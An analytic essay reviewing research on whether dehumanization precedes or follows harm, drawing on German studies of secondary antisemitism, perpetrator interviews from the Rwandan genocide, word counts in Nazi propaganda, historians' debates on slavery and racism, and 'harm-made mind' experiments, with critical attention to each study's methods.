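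Bastian and colleagues suspect that most meat eaters eventually stop feeling any conflict, because their low opinion of farm animals becomes a habit and then part of the culture. A child who grows up with that opinion has nothing to excuse when she learns it. Something similar could happen with people, if one generation came to look down on those it exploited and the next inherited the view. Experiments that last less than an hour can't show whether this happens.

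## German attitudes to Jews after reminders of the Holocaust

Secondary antisemitism is hostility to Jews that exists because of the Holocaust. The idea is that some Germans resent Jews for reminding them of German guilt. A well-known quip, usually attributed to the Israeli psychoanalyst Zvi Rex, is that "the Germans will never forgive the Jews for Auschwitz". Like Tacitus's remark about hating the man one has injured, the quip is about derogation. The studies of secondary antisemitism measured prejudice, and none tested whether Germans deny that Jews can think or feel.

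### Guilt after 1945

In 1955, the philosopher Theodor Adorno interpreted group discussions that the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research had held with Germans in 1950–51. He thought the speakers suppressed a latent sense of guilt by finding fault with Jews. Some complained about Jewish camp survivors living in Germany as displaced persons, and blamed antisemitism on the survivors' behavior. *Zwei Formen des modernen Antisemitismus?* (Imhoff, 2010) quotes Adorno's view that this excuse let the speakers both deny that Germans had been antisemitic during the murders and justify the antisemitism that remained.

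Adorno's colleague Peter Schönbach coined the term "secondary antisemitism" in 1961 to explain why many young Germans were antisemitic. He thought they knew that their parents had taken part in Nazi crimes or failed to act against them, and revived Nazi propaganda to justify their parents' conduct. Unlike a child who grows up thinking little of cows, these young Germans had something to excuse, because they loved people whom they associated with terrible crimes.

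The discussions can't show that guilt caused the speakers' antisemitism. *In Search of Experimental Evidence for Secondary Antisemitism* (Imhoff and Messer, 2019) points out that the speakers may have been antisemitic during the war and stayed that way. They had lived through years of Nazi propaganda. Researchers also argued about the method, and Olick's *Collective Memory and Nonpublic Opinion* (2007) is about that dispute.

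Later surveys have a similar problem, because anyone who dislikes Jews will probably agree with statements such as "Jews exploit the memory of the Holocaust", whether or not they feel guilty. In a survey of 341 people, Imhoff found that agreement with such statements correlated at .74 with older kinds of antisemitism, such as the belief that Jews have too much power (.84 after correction for measurement error). Neither kind of statement implies that Jews have less of a mind, and accusing them of exploiting Germans' bad conscience implies that they are cunning.

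### The lie-detector experiment

The first experimental test was Imhoff and Banse's *Ongoing Victim Suffering Increases Prejudice* (2009). Seventy psychology students rated their agreement with 29 statements about Jews. Three months later, 63 of them came to the laboratory and read a text about German crimes at Auschwitz. One version ended by saying that this history had no direct implications for Jews today, and the other ended by saying that Jews were still suffering, as survivors or their descendants. The students then rated the statements again.

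Since students might hide their prejudice, the experimenters attached electrodes to about half of them and told them, falsely, that the equipment could detect untruthful answers. Students who believed this had a reason to be honest. Psychologists call this method a bogus pipeline.

Students with electrodes became more antisemitic after reading about continuing suffering, while the same text reduced the antisemitism expressed by students without electrodes. The other version changed little in either group. The interaction between text and electrodes had an effect size of f = 0.36, where 0.25 conventionally counts as medium and 0.40 as large. It accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much the students' scores changed, leaving aside whatever the text or the electrodes explained alone.

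However, the group that showed the rise in antisemitism had about ten people. Imhoff and Banse analysed only 48 students, after leaving out 15 who misremembered whether the text had mentioned continuing suffering. Thirteen of the 15 had read that the suffering continued. According to Pacific Standard's *The Backlash of Secondary Anti-Semitism*, these 13 made up 40% of the students who read that version, so about 19 remained, and presumably about half of those wore electrodes.

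Leaving those students out also weakens the comparison. Imhoff and Banse assigned the texts at random, but students who forgot about the suffering may have differed from those who remembered it. The researchers suggested that forgetting was another way of coping. If so, the students who coped this way were missing almost entirely from one side of the comparison.

"Rose" and "fell" here are relative to a predicted score. The researchers predicted each student's second score from the first and analysed how far the actual score was from the prediction. These differences average zero across the sample, so if one group's average is above zero, another's must be below it, even if nobody became less prejudiced.

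Both versions described Auschwitz, so both reminded students of what Germans had done. They differed only in whether the victims' suffering was over. Lerner's observers, who had harmed nobody, also thought less of a victim when they expected her suffering to go on. Even if the result is real, it could therefore come from a wish to see the world as just rather than from guilt.

### Eight studies that did not find it again

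Imhoff won a grant to find out which explanation was right, but his laboratory couldn't reproduce the effect. In 2019 Imhoff and Messer published all eight of its follow-up studies, which had 817 participants in the final analyses. In the table, g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A positive g means the result was in the direction the theory predicts.

| What participants did | People analysed | g |
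|---|---|---|
| Read the 2009 text, some with electrodes | 83 | 0.13 |
| Read about the Holocaust or a massacre in China, some with electrodes | 96 | −0.08 |
| Picked out a Jewish or Christian man's face from memory | 61 | 0.54 |
| The same, with small changes | 94 | 0.17 |
| The same, with a different face | 89 | −0.60 |
| Rated criticisms of Israel | 100 | −0.06 |
| Rated criticisms of Israel after a longer reminder | 196 | 0.02 |
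| Watched news of rocket attacks on an Israeli village | 98 | 0.31 or −0.31 |

The first study was the closest to the original. Among the 44 participants who wore electrodes, the effect was g = 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.71), so the study can't rule out a fairly large effect. It is more informative about guilt, which it measured by having participants judge how strongly made-up words such as "VIKES" expressed guilt, regret and shame, on the theory that people who feel guilty see more guilt in them. Reading about continuing suffering did not significantly raise these ratings (3.25 against 3.06). Among the participants with electrodes, those who seemed to feel guiltier were not significantly more antisemitic (r = .12). The study therefore found no sign of the discomfort that is supposed to change people's view of the victim.

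In the second study, everyone read about victims who were still suffering. Half read about Jewish victims, and half about Chinese victims of the Nanking massacre, which Japanese troops committed. Guilt should make Germans more prejudiced only against Jews, whereas a need to believe in a just world should make them more prejudiced against both groups. Either effect should have been clearer among participants with electrodes, but the electrodes made no difference. Prejudice against Jews fell relative to prejudice against Chinese people, which Imhoff and Messer found hard to explain. The design resembles the comparison that Brennan and colleagues treat as crucial, but here the victims differed as well as the perpetrators.

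Students may no longer have believed in lie detectors, so the next three studies used an indirect measure. Participants saw a man's face and read that he was Jewish or Christian, with or without a mention of the Holocaust. They then chose, 400 times, which of two slightly distorted versions of the face looked more like him. Averaging the chosen versions gives a picture of how each group remembered him, and other people rated how warm he looked in it.

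In the first of these studies, participants remembered the Jewish man as less warm when the text mentioned the Holocaust, but they remembered the Christian man as less warm by about as much, so the result doesn't clearly support the theory. In the third, mentioning the Holocaust made the Jewish man look warmer. These comparisons are weak evidence because each group produced only one averaged picture. In the second and third studies, the researchers had people rate each participant's own picture and found no effect.

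For the studies about Israel, researchers approached passers-by outside Cologne's main station during the 2014 Gaza conflict. They reasoned that people would criticize Israel more openly than they would criticize Jews. Reminders of the Holocaust made no difference to the criticism. The last study measured empathy with Israeli victims of rocket attacks. According to the paper's text, participants felt slightly more empathy after a reminder, but according to its table, they felt slightly less. The difference was not significant.

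Imhoff and Messer describe the average effect across all eight studies as "almost exactly zero". Recalculating it from the published numbers gives −0.03 or 0.05, depending on which version of the empathy result is used, with a margin of error of about ±0.26. The effects varied a lot between studies, and the average is near zero partly because two of the face studies cancel each other out. The average also combines measures of antisemitic beliefs, remembered faces, opinions of Israel and empathy. Even the faces and the empathy ratings don't measure mind denial, since a man can look cold without seeming less able to feel, and the empathy ratings concerned the participants' own feelings.

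Imhoff and Messer accept that the original result may well have been a false positive. They also consider whether circumstances had changed since Imhoff and Banse ran the original experiment in 2007. That year, the German government made a much-publicized agreement with the Jewish Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for Holocaust victims. Germans may have been more sensitive then to the suggestion that they still owed something. This is possible, but it would mean that secondary antisemitism is a reaction to particular public arguments rather than a general effect of guilt.

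### What the unpublished failures change

Psychologists call unpublished results the "file drawer". Suppose an effect doesn't exist and nine laboratories each test for it once. The chance that at least one gets a significant result is about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). If journals publish only significant results, readers won't see the failures.

FORRT's entry on the 2009 experiment, *Ongoing Victim Suffering Increases Prejudice*, lists the 2019 paper as the only replication and its outcome as failed. The original had passed peer review quickly, and none of the reviewers' criticisms concerned the number of participants. Imhoff and Messer say that when one of their own studies failed, they assumed they had the wrong method and tried another. They did not preregister any of the eight studies, and now think that one very large study might have been better.

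In an interview with the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Imhoff drew on the original finding to warn that teachers who try to make pupils feel guilty about the Holocaust might make them more antisemitic. He also said that when science blogs covered the experiment, commenters wrote that Jews should stop whining. He rejected that conclusion, but the commenters could cite a published experiment that nobody could yet counter with the failures.

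Research on infrahumanization may also have unpublished contrary results. The five experiments from 2006 and 2009 all had results in the same direction, but nobody knows how many contrary results went unpublished, so this agreement may be misleading.

### Whether prejudice changes the history

People who dislike Jews may also adjust their view of the Holocaust to fit. Babińska, Rees and Bilewicz (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Secondary Antisemitism* by surveying the same people in 2019 and 2022. Their analyses cover 672 Germans and 662 Poles. Participants estimated the percentages of their own nation who had felt compassion for Jews during the Holocaust, helped them, taken pleasure in their suffering, and collaborated with the Nazis. The researchers scored how flattering each person's view of the history was by subtracting the average estimate for the two bad responses from the average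 for the two good ones.

On average, Germans thought that 25% of Germans had helped Jews and 51% had collaborated. Poles thought that 51% of Poles had helped, although historians estimate that under 2.5% were active rescuers. The researchers also measured traditional antisemitic beliefs, belief in Jewish conspiracies, and secondary antisemitism. These are again measures of prejudice rather than dehumanization, since believing that Jews meet secretly to make plans attributes considerable agency to them.

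The researchers then predicted each person's 2022 view of the history from their 2019 view and their 2019 antisemitism. If antisemitism improves the prediction, more antisemitic people ended up with a more flattering view than others who had started with the same one. They also did the reverse, predicting later antisemitism. The coefficients below are in standard deviations:

| | Germany | Poland |
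|---|---|---|
| Antisemitism in 2019, predicting a flattering history in 2022 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Flattering history in 2019, predicting antisemitism in 2022 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Antisemitism in 2019, predicting antisemitism in 2022 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Flattering history in 2019, predicting the same in 2022 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In both Germany and Poland, antisemitism predicted a more flattering view of the history three years later. A flattering view did not predict later antisemitism in Germany. It did so weakly in Poland, but the link was no longer significant when the researchers resampled their data. Babińska and colleagues conclude that antisemitism leads people to distort the history, and that this challenges the theory of secondary antisemitism.

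The German result is less decisive than it looks because antisemitism hardly changed over the three years (a coefficient of 0.92), which left very little change for anything else to predict. Views of the history changed more, so predictors of them were easier to find. In Poland, where antisemitism was less stable, the confidence intervals for the two directions of prediction overlap (0.07 to 0.24 and −0.01 to 0.15).

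The two measures are also not fully separate, since the questions on secondary antisemitism refer to the Holocaust. More than a third of the original participants dropped out in each country. The paper gives 20% for Germany, but the number of participants there fell from 1,090 to 672, a drop of 38%. Babińska and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could explain both antisemitism and flattering views, and that surveys at three or more points in time would be better. They call their results consistent with a causal effect but not definitive evidence of one, which is more cautious than their subtitle, *Antisemitism as a Cause, Not a Consequence*.

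Some experimental evidence supports the opposite direction. Babińska and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Hungarians read different accounts of their country's part in the Holocaust. Accounts that stressed heroism and forced collaboration increased antisemitism related to the Holocaust but had little effect on antisemitism more broadly.

None of this tests Adorno's claim directly, because he thought that guilt produced the resentment and the model did not include guilt. A German who believes that many Germans helped Jews may feel little guilt, and so have little reason to resent Jews. On Adorno's account, the people most likely to resent Jews are those who know how bad the history was and can't bear it. To find them, a study would have to measure guilt first and antisemitism later, preferably among people who weren't antisemitic to begin with.

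## What came first in Rwanda, Nazi Germany and Atlantic slavery

In an experiment, the harm lasts a few minutes and nobody gets seriously hurt. People who took part in genocide or slavery did far worse, often for months or years, so if harming people changes how one sees them, the change should be larger and easier to find. But nobody assigned them at random to do it, and the evidence of what they thought comes from interviews, propaganda, laws and books. Much of this evidence has dates, so we can ask whether dehumanization came before the harm, after it or both.

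### Rwandans who killed their neighbours

On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the capital that night and began organizing the murder of the Tutsi minority. They and the civilians they recruited killed about 800,000 Tutsi in 100 days. Many of the killers knew their victims. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators from across the country, and nearly 70% had a Tutsi relative.

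Hutu propaganda dehumanized Tutsi before the genocide as well as during it, calling them snakes and cockroaches, as *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* notes. But people can hear such language for years without believing it about their neighbors. Luft (2015), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, argues that ordinary killers mostly didn't believe it at first and came to see Tutsi as less than human by killing them. She analysed 31 interviews that other people had conducted with local killers, taken mainly from *Machete Season*, by the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld, and a book by Straus and the photographer Robert Lyons. She compared the interviews with Human Rights Watch reports and transcripts from the international tribunal.

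The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii's evidence about the early days of the genocide in Rwanda is largely about what people did. One man asked a local official to spare his parents-in-law. The official set conditions, and the man ended up at the front of an attack on other Tutsi. Another recalled that the authorities would leave his friends alone only if he and others killed everyone else on a list. A third, Olivier, whom Fujii described as a willing executioner, met a Tutsi neighbour's boy who was trying to escape and pointed him towards safety. Olivier explained that he had been alone, and that it was hard to save anyone when you were in a big group.

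Luft relies on the killers' own accounts for the later change. Jean-Baptiste told Hatzfeld that a crowd had threatened to kill his Tutsi wife unless he struck a Tutsi man with a machete. He did, and jumped back when he saw the blood. "Later on, we got used to killing without so much dodging around," he said. Another interviewee, Fulgence, said, "The more we cut, the more cutting became child's play to us." A third, Ignace, said that the Tutsi had become "people to throw away, so to speak", and that the killers had changed as well.

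Luft treats all of this as evidence of dehumanization, but only Ignace's remark is about the victims. Jean-Baptiste and Fulgence described getting used to killing. A surgeon gets used to cutting people open without coming to think that patients feel less, and a killer could stop feeling horror while still knowing what he was doing to his victims. Several of the men seem to have dehumanized themselves, including one who said that a man who keeps killing can become a beast without noticing.

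Luft's *Three Stories and Three Questions about Participation in Genocide* (2020), which restates an argument from her 2019 essay, quotes a longer passage from Hatzfeld. The passage begins with a killer frightened by the blood on his machete and ends with the line about child's play. Her footnote shows that it combines extracts from four separate pages of the book, so although it reads like one man's account of how he changed, it can't show that any one person went through the whole change.

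Getting used to killing is also different from justifying it. Luft (2015) argues that people adapt to violence as soldiers do in combat, which doesn't require them to feel guilty. McDoom (2020), in *Radicalization as cause and consequence of violence in genocides and mass killings*, proposes that some killers adopt radical beliefs about their victims to reduce the dissonance between what they have done and what they believed before. He uses this idea to reinterpret testimony from Rwanda, the Holocaust, Bosnia and Cambodia, and adds that people must vary in how easily killing radicalizes them. He thinks this radicalization also helps explain why killers often inflict pain that serves no purpose. His account matches the claim that dehumanization justifies harm already done, except that he thinks radical beliefs can also precede the killing.

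### What killers say years later

Hatzfeld interviewed the men in prison, and his book came out nine years after the genocide. A prisoner who says he was forced to kill and was horrified by it looks better than one who says he had always wanted the Tutsi dead. The first half of Luft's argument, that killers began by seeing their victims as people, is therefore also what a guilty man would want others to believe. The second half is less flattering, because saying that cutting people became child's play does not improve a man's reputation, although "we became cruel" makes cruelty sound like something that happened to the killers.

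Fujii criticized Hatzfeld for not explaining how his own presence might have affected the answers, which Luft acknowledges in a footnote. Memory is also a problem, because by the time of the interviews the men knew that the world regarded the killings as genocide, and they had heard each other's accounts. Luft tried to guard against false testimony by discarding statements that differed significantly from the other interviews or from the official reports. This would remove some invented statements, but it could also remove true ones from a man who really had despised Tutsi from the start.

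Independent records make the first half more credible. The southern region of Butare stayed peaceful for two weeks after the president's death, until extremists replaced its moderate leaders, killed people who resisted and brought in outsiders to begin massacres. There were no group massacres in the district of Giti, where local leaders opposed the killing and extremists never took over. If most Hutu had already thought of Tutsi as vermin, it's hard to see why extremists had to threaten, fine and kill so many Hutu to get the others to join in. Still, saving a relative doesn't prove much about how someone sees other Tutsi, since a man can plead for his wife's parents and think of them as exceptions.

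Luft also writes that propaganda has little if any effect on how civilians see their neighbours. In a study she cites, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that broadcasts by the extremist radio station RTLM accounted for about 10% of participation in the killing. He measured participation, not what listeners thought of Tutsi, so the broadcasts may have worked by telling people that the government wanted them to kill and wouldn't punish them.

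The interviews can't establish the effect of repeated killing either. According to Luft, men who killed only once or twice could still distinguish among Tutsi and even tried to save some, while those who kept killing lost this ability. But the men who kept killing may have been those who thought less of Tutsi to begin with. The same problem arises with the prison guards who beat prisoners and think little of them. The testimony is good evidence that many people killed without first dehumanizing their victims. It is much weaker evidence that killing then led them to dehumanize Tutsi, and it hardly shows that dehumanizing them made anyone feel less guilty.

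### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

Propaganda avoids the problem of memory because it was written at the time. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for mind denial in Nazi texts published between November 1927 and April 1945. They took English translations from an online archive of German propaganda and extracted the passages that referred to Jews, which came to 57,011 words from 140 speeches, articles, posters and other items.

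A computer program then counted words from a list of 326 mental-state terms. Some concern agency, such as "plan" and "think", and others concern experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy". For each month, the program calculated what percentage of the words about Jews came from each category. The researchers also ran the program on passages about other subjects in the same documents, to check whether the writers were using more or fewer mental-state terms in general.

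The study dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians in Belarus and Lithuania. For each category of words, it estimated the monthly trend before that date, any sudden jump at that date, and the change in trend afterwards. The table gives mental-state words per 100 words of text, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

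| | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.004* | +0.01* |
| Experience: jump in July 1941 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| Experience: change in the trend afterwards | +0.009 | −0.02* |
| Agency: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.002 | +0.01* |
| Agency: jump in July 1941 | +0.47* | +0.45* |
| Agency: change in the trend afterwards | +0.01 | −0.02* |

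Before the mass killing began, Nazi propagandists used fewer and fewer words about experience when they wrote about Jews. Over the 164 months, the trend adds up to about 0.7 fewer such words per 100. They used more of these words when writing about other subjects, so the decline was not part of a general change in style. Negative emotion words did not become more common, which suggests that the writers weren't just becoming more hostile. This fits the rival claim that people deny a group's capacity to feel and then find it easier to kill its members.

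If the writers had denied Jews' capacity to feel in order to justify the murders, experience words should have become even rarer after July 1941. Instead, both estimates for the later period are positive, though neither is significant. This is the study's clearest evidence against mind denial as a justification after the fact.

The increase in words about agency fits justification better. Landry and colleagues found that after July 1941, propagandists more often used words such as "plans", "evil", "hatred" and "guilty" in passages about Jews, and less often used words such as "love" and "honor". They speculate that the propagandists were offering a "palliative rationalization" to executioners who felt revulsion after shooting civilians. Portraying Jews as plotting against Germany would make the shootings look like self-defence. But this would justify the killing by blaming the victims, because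 the propagandists were attributing more of a mind to them, and a more malicious one.

The jump in agency words was almost as large in passages that had nothing to do with Jews (0.45 against 0.47), which weakens even this evidence. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and writers in a country at war may well write more about plans and goals on any subject. The later trend did differ. Agency words kept becoming more common in passages about Jews, though that increase fell just short of significance (p = .064), while they became relatively less common elsewhere. The particular words are stronger evidence than the totals, since "evil" and "guilty" aren't ordinary vocabulary for military planning, but Germany's setbacks in the war could explain them too. Landry and colleagues suggest that the Nazis may have seen Jews as a growing threat, and words about threats were more common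 after July 1941.

The data are also sparse. Only 58 of the 210 months had at least 100 words about Jews, and over 80% of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person chose all the passages. Counting words doesn't show whose mental states they describe, so "we know what the Jews want" adds both "know" and "want" to the total, although "know" describes the Germans. Landry and colleagues tested many kinds of words without adjusting for the number of tests, and they call their results suggestive.

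Germany was already persecuting Jews before the Holocaust. The Nazi government organized a boycott of Jewish businesses in 1933, took away Jews' citizenship rights in 1935, and in November 1938 carried out a pogrom in which its supporters burned synagogues and murdered Jews. This persecution covered eight of the nearly fourteen years in which experience words became rarer, so the decline could have helped to excuse it while also preparing the way for the Holocaust. Separating these two roles would require enough text from before 1933 to see whether the decline began before the Nazis had the power to do much harm.

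### Vermin that plot

The psychologist Harriet Over uses words like those that became more common after July 1941 as evidence against the whole idea of dehumanization. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), she points out that Nazi writers constantly described Jews in ways that make sense only for human beings. In *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. A text that the Nazi propaganda office distributed in 1944 described them as an infection and as slanderers who wanted to rule the world. Over concludes that the Nazis at least implicitly saw their victims as human and attacked them because of the cunning and malice they attributed to them. She and her colleagues make the same complaint about research on emotion ratings, that it overlooks nasty human qualities.

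She explains the animal comparisons as efficient insults. Calling people lice conveys at once that they are dirty, low in status, dangerous and all alike. The choice of animal also suggests how to treat them, since a comparison to oxen implies that people should be put to work and one to cockroaches that they should be exterminated. In her view, neither comparison requires anyone to believe that the victims are less than human.

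How perpetrators treat their victims is further evidence that they still see them as human, since there would be no point in humiliating someone they saw as a rat. *Challenging the concept of dehumanization*, a summary from the Danish Institute for International Studies, describes Johannes Lang's argument that guards in the Nazi camps used much of the face-to-face violence to extend their sense of power. Observers took it for dehumanization because it seemed to aim at destroying the victims' human appearance. But a guard who enjoys his power over a prisoner presumably wants the prisoner to be aware of it.

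David Livingstone Smith accepts these facts but draws a different conclusion. In *Real Dehumanization* (Smith, 2025), he argues that people who dehumanize others can't help recognizing them as human, so they regard them as fully human and fully subhuman at the same time. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, is an example. He spoke of "Jewish-led international subhumans" in 1935, and on another occasion granted that of course the Jew was a human being, then added that a flea was an animal too. On Smith's theory, this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, because a being with a human face and a subhuman nature is more frightening than a rat.

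In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020), Over replies that cartoon animals are also both human and not human, and nobody finds them horrifying. That isn't a strong objection, because nobody believes cartoon animals are real. She also asks what could count against Smith's theory if calling people rats supports it and calling them criminals no longer counts against it, which is harder to answer. She proposes coding Nazi propaganda and Rwandan radio for both kinds of description, and says that if animal comparisons are one slur among many, they should appear in the same texts as words like "enemy" and "traitor". But finding them together wouldn't settle the dispute, because Smith's theory predicts this too. He thinks the propagandists saw their victims as both human and not human at once.

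In *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, the philosopher Ben Phillips offers a way to resolve the contradiction. He distinguishes belonging to the human species from being a "true human", which requires a deep commitment to good values. The Nazis may have thought that Jews belonged to the species but were not true humans. To show that "true human" doesn't just mean "ideal person", Phillips asked 204 people about Michael, who is morally perfect, and William, who usually tries to do right but sometimes lies and cheats. They rated Michael as more of an ideal human (75.7 against 56.3 out of 100) but William as more of a true human (83.8 against 64.8).

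If Phillips is right, which is possible, someone can deny people's humanity by calling them evil. This differs greatly from denying that they have minds, because an evil person can plan, hate and suffer. Phillips's view also makes dehumanization very hard to tell apart from severe moral condemnation, as the psychologist Paul Bloom has objected. Once a propagandist has persuaded readers that the victims are guilty, those readers already have an excuse for the killing.

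### Whether slavery created racism

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams wrote, "Slavery was not born of racism: rather, racism was the consequence of slavery." He argued that planters in the Americas wanted cheap labour and at first cared little about the workers' race. They forced Indigenous people to work and bought the services of poor Europeans for a fixed number of years. They turned to Africans because buying an African for life cost about as much as buying a European's labour for ten years. In Williams's account, ideas about African inferiority came later, to defend a system that was already profitable.

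The American historian Barbara Fields made this argument about the United States in her 1990 essay *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America*. Tobacco planters in early Virginia relied mainly on English servants, whom they bought, sold and beat. For several decades after the first Africans arrived in 1619, the colony had no settled law of slavery, and some Africans became free. One of them, Anthony Johnson, acquired land and later held an African in bondage himself. Lawmakers began setting out the rules of slavery in the 1660s. Fields holds that a systematic racial ideology took even longer to develop, and that Americans needed it most after their Revolution. Slavery needs little explanation in a society where nearly everyone is somebody's inferior, but people in a republic that declares liberty a natural right have to explain why some of them don't have it. One answer is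 that those people are different by nature.

This resembles dissonance theory, and it predicts, surprisingly, that slaveholders will dehumanize more as they come to believe more strongly in equality. One law suggests that Virginians adjusted their reasons to fit their interests. English colonists had often justified enslaving Africans by saying they were heathens. That excuse no longer applied when some of the enslaved people became Christians, but the Virginia assembly decided in 1667 that baptism would not set them free.

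Other historians have found prejudice that came before slavery. Winthrop Jordan's *White Over Black* (1968) shows that English travellers described Africans as savage, lustful and somehow connected with apes before England had many slaves of its own. In 1640, well before Virginia's slave laws, a court there punished three servants who had run away together. The two Europeans had to serve four extra years, while the African, John Punch, had to serve for life. Jordan thought slavery and prejudice had generated each other.

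James Sweet traced such ideas back further, to medieval Spain and Portugal and to the Muslim world. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun, for example, wrote in the fourteenth century that Black peoples accepted slavery because they had little that was human and resembled dumb animals. This is a clear case of dehumanization, more than a century older than the Atlantic colonies. But by then traders had been taking enslaved Africans across the Sahara for hundreds of years. The passage therefore shows that the prejudice came before *Atlantic* slavery, but not whether it came before slavery of any kind.

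David Eltis's objection to Williams, in *The Rise of African Slavery in the Americas* (2000), is more damaging because it concerns costs. European governments had plenty of convicts, vagrants and prisoners of war, and shipping them to the Americas as slaves would have been cheaper than buying people in Africa. Yet Europeans hardly considered it, which is difficult to explain if planters cared only about the price of labour. Europeans must already have had a rule about whom they could enslave. But that rule need not have depended on any opinion about the minds of outsiders. People can think it wrong to enslave their own kind and acceptable to enslave foreigners, while knowing that foreigners suffer.

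When the Portuguese chronicler Gomes Eanes de Zurara described the division of African captives at the port of Lagos in 1444, he wrote that parents and children clung to each other and that the captives' humanity made him weep. He still approved of the trade because, he said, the captives had lived like beasts and would now become Christians who could save their souls. He likened them to animals while acknowledging their grief, and a supposed benefit to them reconciled him to their enslavement. In Bandura's terms, he was recasting the act as a worthy cause.

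### An ideology is not a change of mind

Williams and Fields were explaining how a society acquired an idea. Even if they are entirely right, individual slaveholders didn't necessarily come to think less of the people they enslaved because they had enslaved them. Someone born on a Virginia plantation in 1800 could have inherited the opinion, like the child who grows up thinking little of cows. He would then have held it before he enslaved anyone and taken it as permission to do so, even though his society developed the ideology after slavery had begun.

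In Rwanda, the propaganda came before the genocide, yet Luft concludes from interviews conducted by others that many killers came to see Tutsi as less than human only as they killed. So the order of events in a country doesn't reliably show whether a particular person dehumanized the victims before harming them. An ideology can also spread without relieving anyone's guilt. Politicians may promote it to win votes, planters may promote it to protect their property, and other people may repeat it because disagreeing is dangerous.

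Thomas Jefferson wrote down what he thought about Black people, but it is still hard to tell whether he was easing his conscience about slavery or repeating what he had heard as a boy. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he wrote that their griefs were "transient", and that their afflictions were "less felt, and sooner forgotten". This is mind denial in the strict sense, and the kind most useful to a man who owned hundreds of people and sometimes sold them. In the same book he condemned slavery and wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just, so he had the discomfort that the theory requires. But he had grown up among slaveholders and inherited many of the people he owned, and he remarked that slaveholders' children learned tyranny by watching their parents.

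A better test would be people who grew up without slavery, later became slaveholders, and wrote about Black people both before and after. Thomas Thistlewood came close. He left England for Jamaica in 1750, at 29, worked as an overseer, bought slaves of his own and kept a diary for more than thirty years. He recorded in great detail the floggings and rapes he committed, but wrote very little about what he thought of his victims.

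## When harm makes people see more mind in the victim

After the mass killing of Jews began, Nazi propagandists wrote more about the plans and hatred they attributed to Jews, and so portrayed them as having more of a mind. In some psychology experiments, participants also saw more of a mind in a victim because someone had harmed it. In others, the reason for the harm affected whether participants' view of the victim changed.

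### A patient, a robot and a corpse

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, reported five experiments, four of which found that people attributed more mind to a victim who had been deliberately harmed. In one, participants read about a nurse who intentionally unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. They attributed more mind to the patient than people who read that the nurse had done her job. Participants also attributed more mind to a robot, and even to a corpse, if someone had harmed it on purpose.

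The researchers think this happens because people expect a wrong to involve two minds, one that intends the harm and one that suffers it. If a story has a cruel nurse and a patient who can't suffer, readers imagine that the patient can. Ward and colleagues consider this an error, since a corpse can't experience anything.

In the fifth experiment, participants who read about harm to a conscious victim attributed *less* mind to that victim. Only the first four experiments found that harm made people see more mind in the victim, although a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, described all five as consistently finding this.

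Part of this reversal could come from the rating scale. People presumably rate a corpse near the bottom and a healthy adult near the top, so both ratings have more room to move towards the middle than away from it. If an upsetting story merely makes people answer less carefully, ratings of corpses will rise and those of healthy adults will fall.

All the participants were observers who had not starved anyone. A reader who is angry with the nurse has no reason to play down what the patient feels, but the nurse does. The first four experiments are therefore compatible with the claim that people who do harm deny their victims' minds. The fifth fits that claim less well, because its readers saw less of a mind in a conscious victim even though they had nothing to justify. Lerner's observers likewise thought less of a woman when someone else was giving her electric shocks.

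Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures to test Ward's account against the idea that cruel treatment leads people to deny the victim's humanness. People saw more mind in artificial beings when they were harmed, as Ward and colleagues would expect, but also dehumanized them less when intentions were good. Kindness to a robot may therefore also make it seem more human.

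### Hurting a stranger for money or as punishment

According to Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, whether dehumanizing a victim makes harm easier depends on why people do the harm. Someone who hurts a stranger for money would be more comfortable if the stranger felt little. But for someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer, denying the wrongdoer's mind would make the punishment pointless, because the wrongdoer must be able to deserve it, feel it and understand what it is for.

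They tested this in five experiments with American participants recruited online and paid 25 cents each. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how capable the victims were of planning, of feeling pain, of love and compassion, and of anger and hatred. Because the list includes both kind and hostile emotions, a low average is better evidence that participants denied the victims' minds than ratings that mix lack of humanity with nastiness.

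The first two experiments were surveys. In the first, of 187 people, some said how much they approved of buying goods made in sweatshops and of experimenting on animals. Those who saw less of a mind in the workers and animals approved more (r = −.39). Others said how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers, and their answers were unrelated to how much mind they saw in those victims (r = −.01). The second survey, of 101 people, was about drone strikes. Participants who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that killed civilians as collateral damage (r = −.34). The link was not significant for strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists (r = .11).

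In both surveys, participants stated their approval before they rated the victims' minds. Someone who has just approved of sweatshop goods may play down the workers' feelings to defend that answer, or may have thought little of their feelings all along. Either would produce the same correlation.

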